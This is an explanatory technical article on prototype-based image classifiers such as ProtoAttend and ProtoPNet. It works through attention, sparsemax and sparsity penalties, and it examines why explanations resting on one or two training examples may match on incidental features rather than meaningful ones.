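# Explanations from too few examples: when a model's prototypes separate classes by features that mean nothing to people

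## Classifiers that explain a decision by showing training examples

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to classes, such as photographs to species or skin images to "melanoma" and "benign". It learns to do this from training examples that people have already labelled. An example-based (or case-based) explanation justifies a decision by showing similar past cases. Some researchers build this into the classifier itself, so that each decision is based on a few training examples, which also serve as the explanation.

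*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) describes a classifier of this sort. In one case from its appendix, the model correctly labelled a photograph of a leopard, and only one training photograph carried any weight in the decision. That photograph also showed a leopard, and its coat pattern seemed relevant to the researchers, but they found it "not fully satisfying" that the example did not look more like the input. They add that relying on a single example was statistically rare with their settings. In a footnote elsewhere, they suggest that a model pushed to use only one or two examples may sometimes pick them by features that separate the classes but mean little to people.

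### Encoders, latent space and prototypes

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge their similarity, because moving the same leopard slightly to the left changes many pixels. A neural network therefore starts with an encoder, which turns an input into a list of numbers. The space of all such lists is called the latent space. Each image is a point in this space, and the model treats two images as similar when their points are close together or when another comparison of their lists gives a high score.

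Training adjusts the encoder mainly to help the later layers predict the correct label, so examples that are close in latent space may not look alike to a person. Arık and Pfister point out that in an ordinarily trained network, common distance measures fail to pick out the examples that people find relevant.

A prototype is a training example, or a part of one, that a model compares with the input and uses to decide.

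### Deciding by examples, or looking them up afterwards

Not every system that displays training examples decides by them. A developer can take an ordinary trained classifier, run all the training images through its encoder, and then display, for each new input, the training images whose points lie nearest. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, survey such retrieval methods. One of the simplest, which they credit to Caruana and colleagues, measures the distance between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ as

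$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_2$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The retrieved images played no part in the decision. If nobody had looked them up, the label would have been the same. They can also mislead in duller ways: where training data are thin, the nearest neighbour may still be a long way off, and it may be an image to which the model gives a different label.

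A prototype model compares the input with examples as part of calculating the class scores, so changing a prototype can change those scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) make this their main claim against methods that explain an already trained network. They write in *This Looks Like That* that their explanations are "actually used during classification".

Prototype models also differ in how much of an example they compare. ProtoAttend compares whole examples, which it picks for each input from a large pool of candidates. An earlier network by Oscar Li and colleagues also used whole-image prototypes, but it needed a second network to turn them into images, and for natural photographs those images did not look realistic. Chen's group compared parts of images instead, so a beak can match one prototype and a wing another, and the reader has a smaller area to search for the resemblance.

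### ProtoPNet step by step

The model in that paper is ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. Chen's group trained it to distinguish 200 bird species. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 papers on part-prototype models, treats ProtoPNet as the first neural design of its kind.

A photograph, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, first goes through a convolutional network, which scans the image for local patterns. The network outputs a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to one patch of the photograph and holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The designers choose the length of the list by testing.

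The model stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length as a cell. For every prototype $p_j$ the model computes the squared distance to each encoded patch $\tilde z$ of the input $z$, converts it into a similarity, and keeps the best value:

$$g_{p_j}(z)=\max_{\tilde z\,\in\,\text{patches}(z)}\log\frac{\lVert \tilde z-p_j\rVert_2^2+1}{\lVert \tilde z-p_j\rVert_2^2+\epsilon}$$

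Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. When a patch matches the prototype exactly, the score is at its maximum, $\log(1/\epsilon)$. As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the score falls towards 0. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If $\epsilon$ is small enough to ignore, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

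The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species. In a worked example with a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scores 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of that species, and the wing scores 4.392 for similarity to a prototypical wing. If both weights were 1, their value at the start of training, these matches would add 10.891 to the woodpecker total. The model calculates a total for every other species in the same way and picks the species with the highest total, and a person can check the arithmetic.

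None of this yet gives anyone a picture to look at. During the first stage of training the prototypes are free-floating lists of numbers, which the training algorithm shifts together with the encoder to reduce three costs. One is misclassification. The cluster cost is high when a training image has no patch close to a prototype of its own species, and the separation cost is high when its patches come close to prototypes of other species. A prototype that results from this process may correspond to no real image. So the next stage replaces it with the nearest encoded patch from the training images of its own class:

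$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in \mathcal{Z}_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{Z}_j$ is the set of all those patches. The prototype is now exactly the encoding of a patch in some training photograph, and that patch can go on the screen. The swap could in principle spoil the classifier. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a correct label survives it if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class was far enough ahead of the runner-up. A final stage readjusts the last layer and pushes the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the model depends less on reasoning of the form "it is not that, so it must be this".

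On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six encoders.

The software enlarges the map of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph and shows the viewer the smallest box around the top 5 per cent of values. The box marks a location, but Elhadri and colleagues note that the match does not specify whether shape, colour or texture made the two patches similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the model matched their colour when it matched their shape.

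### Why designers want few prototypes

A list of 2,000 prototypes is too long for people to read. The argument for a shorter list predates ProtoPNet, but it originally had a different purpose. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) wanted to give specialists a "condensed view" of a large dataset, made up of a few representative cases. Their method draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate example. It then looks for a small set of balls that covers as many examples of the class, and as few of other classes, as possible. They tried it on 7,291 handwritten digits from US postal codes. The first 88 prototypes include sevens with and without a serif, but no sevens that could pass for a one. They include many more zeros than ones, because people write zeros in more varied ways.

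Arık and Pfister quote Bien and Tibshirani's "condensed view" as the principle behind ProtoAttend, but Bien and Tibshirani condensed a dataset, while ProtoAttend condenses the grounds for a single decision. For a model like ProtoAttend, sparsity means how few prototypes carry nearly all the weight in one decision. The older method was also less strict about the number of prototypes than "condensed view" suggests. Bien and Tibshirani generally set the penalty for an extra prototype so low that it only broke ties between sets with equally good coverage. That is a reason to drop redundant examples, but not to prefer one or two examples to five.

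A second argument comes from the limits of human memory. Arık and Pfister write that a person can interpret only a limited number of objects, and cite Miller's 1956 psychology paper. *The Magical Number Seven* reviewed experiments in which people repeated back lists of items, and found a span of about seven for many kinds of material. The limit applies to the number of chunks, or familiar units, largely regardless of how much information each one holds. In one experiment, people could repeat back about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words.

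Later estimates for things people see are lower. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, cite abundant evidence for a limit of three or four simple visual items. The limit is lower for more complex items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes an experiment by Alvarez and Cavanagh that found a span of four to five for colours but only one to two for shaded cubes. These experiments measured what people remember after the items are gone, whereas someone reading an explanation can look back and forth between examples on the screen. The figures therefore don't establish that a designer should show very few prototypes, even though a photograph of a leopard is surely more complex than a shaded cube. Memory research supports showing a handful of prototypes rather than several hundred, but it is weak evidence for any particular small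 number.

Arık and Pfister also use sparsity to make their model more robust to wrongly labelled training data. However, Elhadri and colleagues report that a very small set of stored prototypes is easier for people to interpret, while a larger set allows the model to learn more meaningful ones.

### Features that separate classes and features that people accept as reasons

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) gives the example of a set of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A discriminative feature is a property that helps tell the classes apart, whether or not a person would notice it. The camel's hump and the sand are both discriminative here. The hump is also perceptually meaningful, because a person can see it and would accept it as a reason for the label "camel". The sand is an incidental feature, because it separates the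 classes in this collection but has nothing to do with what a camel is.

Networks do learn features of this kind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how they misclassify cows in unexpected places such as a beach. Some incidental features are easy to see. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) reports that a network often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. Other incidental features, such as certain fine-grained patterns in the pixels, are almost invisible to people.

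A prototype model might label a photograph of a cow correctly and show, as its reason, a training photograph of another cow in a meadow. If the two encodings match because of the grass, the training photograph is a confounded prototype, one that the model matches by an incidental feature. A viewer who sees a cow in both photographs cannot tell that the match depends on the grass.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

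The meadow photograph is a convincing explanation that hides how the model reached its decision. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who receives a forecast of reoffending with an explanation. An explanation that persuades the judge without reflecting the model's reasoning may be the worst outcome. Poché and colleagues report that people in user studies generally found examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation, which is evidence that examples are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

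Prototype models start with an advantage in faithfulness because the example they show did enter the calculation. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when a method is called "inherently interpretable", as Arık and Pfister call ProtoAttend, the claim needs checking by the same standards as any explanation produced after the fact. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, which weigh some parts of an input more than others, in the same terms before later work cast doubt on them, and ProtoAttend uses attention to weigh its training examples. Jacovi and Goldberg add that asking people can't settle the question, since anyone who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. They recommend measuring faithfulness by degrees because they expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful. There is still no agreed measure. *Enhancing Understanding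 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes research on language models as relying on several indirect tests, whose results can vary from one task or model to the next.

The meadow photograph faithfully shows which example counted but not which feature did, and the viewer will probably assume it was the horns and legs. The leopard decision did rest on the one photograph shown, but that explanation still didn't satisfy the people who had built the model.

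## How a model is made to rely on one or two examples

In the leopard case, one photograph received all the weight because of how Arık and Pfister use attention. Their model gives each candidate example a weight, then takes a weighted average of the examples' contributions.

### Scoring the candidates

When ProtoAttend classifies an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, it picks its prototypes from 32,768 training photographs. An encoder processes both the new image and these candidates. After training, the encoded candidates no longer change, so the model can store them and reuse them for every new input. But during training the encoder keeps changing, so the model has to encode its candidates again at every step. Memory limits it to 1,024 candidates at a time, which it draws at random from the training data. Even with this limit, training on CIFAR-10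 took 4.45 times as long as training an ordinary classifier.

Small extra layers turn the encoder's output into shorter lists of numbers. The frog gets a query of 16 numbers. Each candidate gets a key of 16 numbers, which the model compares with the query, and a value of 128 numbers, which is what the candidate contributes to the decision if the model picks it.

To compare the query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of candidate $j$, the model multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the length $d$ of the lists:

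$$s_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In a small invented example, each list has four numbers, so the square root of its length is 2. The frog's query is (1, 1, 0, 0).

| Candidate | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.0 |
| B | (1, 0.6, 0, 3) | (1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.8 |
| C | (0.2, 0, 2, 2) | 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 |

Candidate B scores almost as high as A, although its last number is 3 and the query's is 0, because a position where the query has a zero adds nothing to the score, whatever the key contains. An example in ProtoAttend can therefore score well while differing from the input in ways that the query leaves out. ProtoPNet's squared distance would have penalized B heavily for the difference in the last number.

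Training determines what the 16 numbers represent. Arık and Pfister wanted the weights to reflect a perceptual relation between the input and the examples, but they deliberately did not build in a fixed measure of similarity. The model learns whichever comparison helps its overall performance.

### From scores to a label

A function $n$ then converts the scores of all $D$ candidates into weights $p_1,\dots,p_D$, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The model averages the candidates' values $v_j$ by these weights and passes the result to a final layer $g$, which produces a score for each class:

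$$\hat y=g\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{D}p_j\,v_j\Big)$$

The frog's own value does not appear in this formula. The photograph affects the label only through its query, which determines the weights. (In training, the same final layer also has to label the input from its own value, and from an equal mixture of the two.)

Because the final layer is linear, the score for "frog" is the weighted average of the "frog" scores that each prototype would produce alone. Suppose A alone would give 4 for "frog" and 0 for "bird", B would give 3 and 1, and C, a photograph of a bird, would give −2 and 4. With weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the model's scores are 3.6 for "frog" and 0.4 for "bird". A reader who knows the weights can see how much each photograph contributed to the result.

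### Sparsemax

The usual choice for the function $n$ is softmax:

$$\operatorname{softmax}_j(s)=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

For the scores 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every candidate gets some weight, however poor the match. This hardly matters with three candidates, but with 32,768 the small weights add up. If one candidate scored 5 points higher than all the others, and the others were tied, it would still get less than 0.5% of the weight. It would need a lead of about 10.4 points to get half the weight.

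Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a replacement that can give a weight of exactly zero. Sparsemax treats the list of scores as a point in space and looks for the nearest point that is a valid list of weights:

$$\operatorname{sparsemax}(s)=\arg\min_{p\in\Delta}\lVert p-s\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of all lists with no negative numbers and a sum of 1. Finding that point takes little work. The computer subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces any negative result with zero. The threshold has to be such that the remaining numbers add up to 1.

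For the frog, the procedure ranks the candidates from highest score to lowest. The candidate at rank $k$, with score $s_{(k)}$, stays if $1+k\,s_{(k)}$ is greater than the sum of the top $k$ scores. A stays because 2 is greater than 1.0, and B stays because 2.6 is greater than 1.8. C drops out because 1.3 is less than 1.9. The threshold is the sum of the surviving scores, minus 1, divided by the number of survivors, which gives (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4. Subtracting the threshold from the surviving scores gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 0.4, while C gets 0.

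Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes how many candidates survive:

| Scores | Softmax weights | Sparsemax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 |
| 3.0, 2.4, 0.3 (times 3) | 0.62, 0.34, 0.04 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 |
| 6.0, 4.8, 0.6 (times 6) | 0.77, 0.23, 0.003 | 1, 0, 0 |

Sparsemax puts all the weight on the best candidate once it leads the runner-up by at least 1. The original lead here is 0.2, so multiplying by 5 is enough. Softmax approaches that result but never reaches it.

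*On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018) makes this effect adjustable. It adds a setting $\lambda$, which must be less than 1, and shows that this amounts to dividing the scores by $1-\lambda$ before applying sparsemax. A setting of 5/6 multiplies the scores by 6. ProtoAttend has no such setting, but training can produce the same effect by making the numbers in the queries or keys larger. Doubling a query, for example, doubles every score. In both cases, a model can go from several prototypes to one without changing how it ranks them, because a higher score never leads to a lower weight.

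In that case the remaining example is the one that already ranked first, and the viewer loses only the others. But a lone prototype is easy to misread as an especially good match. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the sparsemax weights unchanged, so the weights depend on the gaps between scores, not on how well any candidate matches the input. If the three scores were 1.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first candidate would get all the weight. If they were 9.0, 8.9 and 8.8, the candidates would share it, at about 0.43, 0.33 and 0.23, even though each matches the input far better than the lone prototype did. The leopard's single prototype led the other candidates by at least 1, which doesn't mean it was close to the input.

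Sparsemax also affects what the model can learn. Training involves estimating how a slight change in each of the model's numbers would affect its errors, then adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. By Martins and Astudillo's formulas, a slight change in the score of a candidate with zero weight has no effect on any weight. When one candidate has all the weight and a clear lead, a slight change in any score has no effect. The model then gets no signal from this input at that step about whether another candidate would have been a better choice. It gets another chance the next time the input comes up, because it will have drawn other candidates.

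### A penalty for spreading the weight

Sparsemax allows zeros but doesn't ask for them. To push the number of prototypes down further, Arık and Pfister add a term to the cost that training tries to reduce:

$$L_{\text{sparse}}=-\sum_{j}p_j\log(p_j+\epsilon)$$

Here $p_j$ is again the weight of candidate $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Training averages the term over all the inputs processed in one step. Apart from $\epsilon$, the term is the entropy of the weights, a standard measure of how widely they spread. For a single input with softmax weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, it is about 1.04. For sparsemax weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is about 0.67, and for 0.8 and 0.2 it is about 0.50. Its minimum is zero, when one example has all the weight.

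A coefficient sets how much this term counts relative to the classification errors. Arık and Pfister used 0.0003 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing in ten classes, and 0.00008 for CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, moving from an even split between two examples to a single example lowers the loss by about 0.0002. An image whose correct label the model gives 99 per cent probability has a classification loss of about 0.01, about fifty times as much. Such a weak penalty probably has a large effect because many different choices of prototypes classify the training images about equally well, so a small difference in loss is enough to decide between them.

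The penalty depends only on the weights, so it is zero whether all the weight goes to a photograph of a very similar frog or to one of an aeroplane. The classification loss rules out most of the aeroplanes, but it is the same for two frogs whose values lead to the same class scores.

Training with the penalty may change which example the model ranks first, as well as the weights. Training can reduce the penalty by enlarging the queries and keys, which keeps the ranking the same, or by changing the encoder so that a different candidate ranks first, and the formula doesn't favour either.

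### Counting prototypes

How many prototypes a decision rests on depends on where one stops counting. With softmax the literal answer is always "all of them", and even sparsemax can leave a tail of examples with very little weight. Arık and Pfister therefore sort the weights from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 50, 90 or 95 per cent of the total. Take eight candidates with these weights:

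| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Running total | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Two prototypes are enough for 50 per cent, five for 90 per cent and six for 95 per cent. (The weights in Arık and Pfister's own illustration add up to 1.2, so it is no use for checking the method.)

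They describe the result as a share of the decision, which is only roughly right. In the frog example, A had 60 per cent of the weight but supplied 2.4 of the 3.2 points by which "frog" beat "bird", or 75 per cent. An example that scores about the same for both classes can have a large weight but do little to separate them. The model rescales the values to keep their size comparable, which probably limits the discrepancy without removing it.

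### What happened to accuracy

Arık and Pfister then compared versions of the model with an ordinary classifier that had the same encoder. The counts are medians over the test images.

| Dataset | Version | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes for 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary classifier | 94.74 | – | – | – |
| | Softmax | 94.42 | 712 | 2,320 | 2,702 |
| | Sparsemax | 94.42 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
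| | Sparsemax with penalty | 94.47 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary classifier | 91.97 | – | – | – |
| | Softmax | 91.69 | 317 | 1,453 | 1,898 |
| | Sparsemax | 91.44 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| | Sparsemax with penalty | 91.26 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the number of prototypes needed for 95 per cent of the weight falls from 2,702 to 11 and then to 2, and accuracy hardly changes. The difference between 94.42 and 94.47 per cent is five of the 10,000 test images, in favour of the sparsest version. On CIFAR-10, the sparsest version gets 43 more of the 10,000 test images wrong than the softmax version. On census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, the number of prototypes falls from 12,419 to 7, and accuracy falls by about a quarter of a percentage point.

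The softmax version relies on too many examples for "explanation by example" to describe it well. Fashion-MNIST has the same number of training images in each class, so a random set of 32,768 candidates would contain about 3,300 of each. The softmax version needed 2,702 examples to account for 95 per cent of the weight, and when its prediction was right, about 93 per cent of the weight on average was on examples of the predicted class. Such a decision is closer to comparing the input with the average of a whole class than with any particular case. The weights need to be somewhat sparse for a person to be able to examine the examples behind a decision.

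Going from 11 prototypes to 2 is harder to justify on those grounds, since a person can look at 11 small pictures. It also takes the model to the edge of the range that Arık and Pfister warn about in a footnote, where the settings yield one or two prototypes "in most cases". On Fashion-MNIST with the penalty, one or two prototypes carried at least 95 per cent of the weight for at least half of the test images.

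A developer who watched only the accuracy would have had no reason to stop, and on Fashion-MNIST would have chosen the sparsest version. Accuracy counts correct labels, and a prototype affects the label only through the class scores. In the frog example, the scores favour "frog" with either softmax or sparsemax, and they would still favour it if someone replaced A with a quite different photograph that had the same value. The small loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the model mislabelled a few more images, but not whether the prototypes were any good for the 91 per cent that it labelled correctly. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that high accuracy and a small number of prototypes are not enough to show that a part-prototype model is interpretable.

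### Other ways to cut the number

Other models rely on few prototypes without using attention over a database. The most direct way is to take a maximum. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) does this by scoring each class only on its best-matching prototype. ProtoTree, a decision tree, sends each input down one path, so the explanation includes only the prototypes on that path, about eight for a photograph of a bird. Nauta and colleagues instead designed their training objective so that over 99 per cent of the weights between prototypes and classes end up at zero.

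Pruning starts with too many prototypes and then removes some. ProtoPShare prunes a trained ProtoPNet from 2,000 bird prototypes to 400, which is still a lot.

Bhattacharyya, Dutta and Mitra (2026) combine pruning with attention in ADAPT, the system they describe in *Adaptive Prototype-Based Interpretable Grading of Prostate Cancer*. They object that ordinary pruning permanently removes prototypes that might be useful for some patients. ADAPT keeps all its prototypes and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 for every patch of tissue on a slide. Unlike ProtoAttend's weights, these do not have to add up to 1, so several prototypes can count fully at the same time. A penalty lowers the weight of prototypes that respond to slides without the cancer grade they are supposed to represent.

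The researchers tried three to six prototypes per class and got the best results with four. Three were too few to cover the tissue's varied appearance, and with five or six, more of the prototypes were redundant. The weighting and the penalty together raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, from 0.813 to 0.831.

Even with four prototypes per class, some were poor. Those with weights below 0.5 often showed connective tissue, healthy cells, noise or the pattern of a different grade, while those with higher weights showed the gland structures that define the grade. But the penalty only tests whether a prototype responds to the right slides, so a staining artefact that occurred only on slides of one grade would pass as easily as a gland. To see which a prototype had picked up, Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to compare it with images in which the cancerous areas were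 already marked.

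## Why a correct decision can rest on an example that matches on incidental features

Arık and Pfister warn about sparsity in a footnote to the sentence that reports how few prototypes their model needs. They write that "excessively high sparsity", such as settings that yield one or two prototypes in most cases, may sometimes lower the quality of the prototypes "due to overfitting to discriminative features that are less perceptually meaningful". They present this as something they observed, but they give no measurements, don't say how often it happened or on which dataset, and don't compare one model's prototypes at two levels of sparsity. They kept the wording in the 2020 journal version, and in an appendix they still left measuring prototype quality to future work.

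"Overfitting" is an odd word for the problem, because an overfitted model normally does well on its training data and worse on new data. On Fashion-MNIST, the sparsest of the three prototype versions had the highest test accuracy, by a small margin, so its features worked on new images too. If the footnote is right, the example on the screen looked less like the input.

The footnote doesn't explain how this would happen, but several mechanisms could produce it. Researchers have demonstrated some of them, mostly in other kinds of network, and the rest are inferences.

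### The training loss rewards the right label

Training does not reward a model for choosing an example that looks like the input. A comparison by Arık and Pfister shows how large the effect of this can be. In their model, the final layer can label a training image from the image's own value, its prototypes or an equal mixture of the two. They trained the softmax version on Fashion-MNIST with different combinations of these predictions in the loss. The last column gives, for correct predictions, the average share of the weight on prototypes of the predicted class.

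| Predictions that the loss covers | Accuracy from own value (%) | Accuracy from prototypes (%) | Weight on the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own value | 94.28 | 13.13 | 0.029 |
| Prototypes | 10.92 | 94.21 | 0.103 |
| Equal mixture | 94.01 | 94.25 | 0.927 |
| Own value and prototypes | 94.37 | 94.38 | 0.931 |
| Gradual shift from own value to prototypes | 94.14 | 94.18 | 0.927 |
| All three | 94.37 | 94.45 | 0.928 |

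When the loss covered only the prediction from prototypes, the model labelled 94.21 per cent of the test images correctly. But for those images, it put about nine tenths of the weight on prototypes showing clothing from other classes. The share on prototypes from the correct class was 0.103, roughly what one would expect if weight were assigned without regard to the ten classes.

A footnote in the paper explains that the model could give all its weight to examples from some other, predetermined class and still achieve perfect accuracy. Suppose it picks bags whenever the input is a sandal, and shirts whenever the input is a bag. If the final layer turns the values of bags into the label "sandal", and the values of shirts into "bag", every label is right even though the explanations are absurd. The published averages don't show what pattern this network had learned. But when the same final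 layer received an image's own value, it was right only 10.92 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, so the values no longer described the images they came from.

The fix is to train the same final layer to label each image from its own value as well. A sandal's value then has to produce the label "sandal", and the obvious way to get that label from prototypes is to put the weight on sandals. With any of the last four losses in the table, the share of the weight on the predicted class rises to about 0.93. Arık and Pfister chose the loss with all three predictions because its prototypes looked slightly better to them in some cases.

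These losses enforce a shared class but not a shared appearance. Arık and Pfister sometimes add another term that rewards weight on examples with the correct label, but it rewards all such examples equally, so a sandal of the same style as the input, seen from the same angle, gets no more reward than a very different sandal. Any closer resemblance is a by-product of the encoder, which tends to give similar images similar encodings. Arık and Pfister report that the prototypes with the largest weights generally do look like the input.

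This experiment is the strongest evidence that a correct label can rest on irrelevant examples, but it provides little evidence about sparsity because the softmax version spreads its weight over hundreds of images. The loss does not require resemblance, however many prototypes there are.

### One example cannot average out variation

A simple invented model shows how sparsity could matter. In it, an encoder gives each photograph of a cow or camel one score for shape and one for background. On both scores, cows average −1 and camels average +1. Within each class, both scores are normally distributed. The shape score depends heavily on the animal's pose and has a standard deviation of 1, while the background score has a standard deviation of 0.4.

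Now suppose that the model sees only the average score of $n$ prototypes, all from the correct class, and answers "camel" if that average is above zero. Averaging $n$ independent examples divides the standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\sqrt n$, so the share of wrong answers is

$$\text{error}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

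| Prototypes averaged | Error by shape | Error by background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 2.3% | under 0.001% |
| 16 | 0.003% | practically zero |

With 16 prototypes, the model can classify by shape with almost no loss of accuracy, but with only one, switching from shape to background removes about 15 errors per 100 decisions. Training favours that switch whether or not the background has anything to do with camels. Arık and Pfister list the sky behind aeroplanes among the features that their CIFAR-10 inputs and prototypes share, and the sky plausibly varies less between photographs than an aeroplane's outline does.

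Adding prototypes removes the need to favour the steadier cue, background, but it doesn't give the model a reason to prefer the meaningful one, shape. If the two scores vary independently, the best way to combine them gives background 6.25 times the weight of shape, however many prototypes there are. With 16 prototypes, departing from that weighting does almost no harm.

Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, worked out similar mathematics for a related kind of model, the prototypical network. It represents each class by the average encoding of $k$ labelled examples and assigns a new input to the class with the nearest average. (In that field the average itself goes by the name "prototype", although it is usually not the encoding of any real image.) Let $\alpha$ be the squared distance from the input to the wrong class's average,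 minus the squared distance to the right one's. The model is correct when $\alpha$ is positive, so for a given average margin, errors become likelier as $\alpha$ varies more. Cao and colleagues show that, for normally distributed encodings with the same spread in every class, the variance of $\alpha$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\alpha\mid a,b)\big]\le 8\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_c\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1k\big)\Sigma_c+2\Sigma\Big)\Big)$$

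Here $a$ and $b$ are the two classes, $\Sigma_c$ describes how much encodings vary within a class, $\Sigma$ describes how far apart the class means are, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The factor $1+1/k$ multiplies the variation within each class. The 1 comes from the variation of the input, and the $1/k$ comes from the variation of the averaged examples. The factor is about 1.06 with 16 examples and 2 with one.

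Cao and colleagues conclude from this that, if training in effect raises their lower bound on accuracy, then training with few examples puts more emphasis on making the members of a class alike, and training with many puts more on moving the classes apart. One of their measurements is consistent with this. When they tested with a single example per class, a network trained with ten was 9 percentage points less accurate than a network trained with one, so the number of examples does affect what an encoder learns. They also hypothesize that the best encoder for one example per class uses fewer independent dimensions than the best encoder for ten. But they study accuracy, and a feature that varies little within a class may well be one that people would accept, such as a zebra's stripes.

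There are also several ways in which a real encoder could escape the trap in the cow and camel model:

- It can learn to recognise a hump from many angles. If that brought the standard deviation of the shape score down to 0.4, shape would be as useful as background.
- It can keep both cues. The best combination of the two errs in 0.35 per cent of cases with one prototype, against 0.62 per cent for background alone, so there is still a small reward for looking at the animal.
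- It can choose its example well. The invented model draws a camel at random, while ProtoAttend has thousands of candidates and may pick one that stands in clear profile.

The last of these matters most for ProtoAttend. If the model can pick an unmistakable camel, a single prototype is no noisier than sixteen. The difficulty is then recognising from the query alone that it should select camels, which is just as hard with sixteen prototypes as with one. How much averaging helps in practice depends on how much the model relies on combining examples rather than choosing them. Arık and Pfister report no experiment that separates the two, so the averaging argument remains an inference, with some support from a related type of model.

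### A strong penalty can force the choice too early

The effect of sparsity early in training is better documented. In an appendix, Arık and Pfister train the softmax version on Fashion-MNIST with sparsity coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.1 and track the median number of prototypes during training. They write that with high coefficients, the model gets stuck at a point where it has to decide from a few prototypes before the encoder has learned properly. Accuracy is then typically much lower.

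At the start of training, the encoder has learned nothing useful, and the weight might be spread evenly over the 1,024 candidates, giving an entropy of about 6.9. With a coefficient of 0.1, putting all the weight on one candidate lowers the loss by about 0.69, and the model can do this without learning anything about clothes. For comparison, guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3 per prediction. With the coefficient of 0.0003 that Arık and Pfister eventually used with sparsemax, the same shift in weight lowers the loss by only about 0.002.

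Once the weight is concentrated, it is hard to move. With softmax, a small change in a candidate's score changes its weight $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a candidate with half the weight and about 0.001 for one with a thousandth of it. If a sandal would make a better prototype but has almost no weight, training hardly changes its weight.

Arık and Pfister report lower accuracy but don't report what the prototypes looked like in these runs. It would therefore be a guess to say that ProtoAttend's early choices rest on crude features such as overall brightness, even though a network learns those first. A developer would notice the lower accuracy, but the problem described in the footnote is harder to spot. A half-trained encoder also can't explain the leopard, because the model in that example used features from a network that had already been trained.

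### When the members of a class become nearly identical

Training for too long might cause trouble as well. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when a classifier is trained further after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 networks across three designs and seven image collections, including Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. As training continued, the last-layer encodings of images with the same label drew together around their class mean. The class means spread out until they were equally far apart, and the network came to give each image the label of the nearest class mean. They named this pattern neural collapse.

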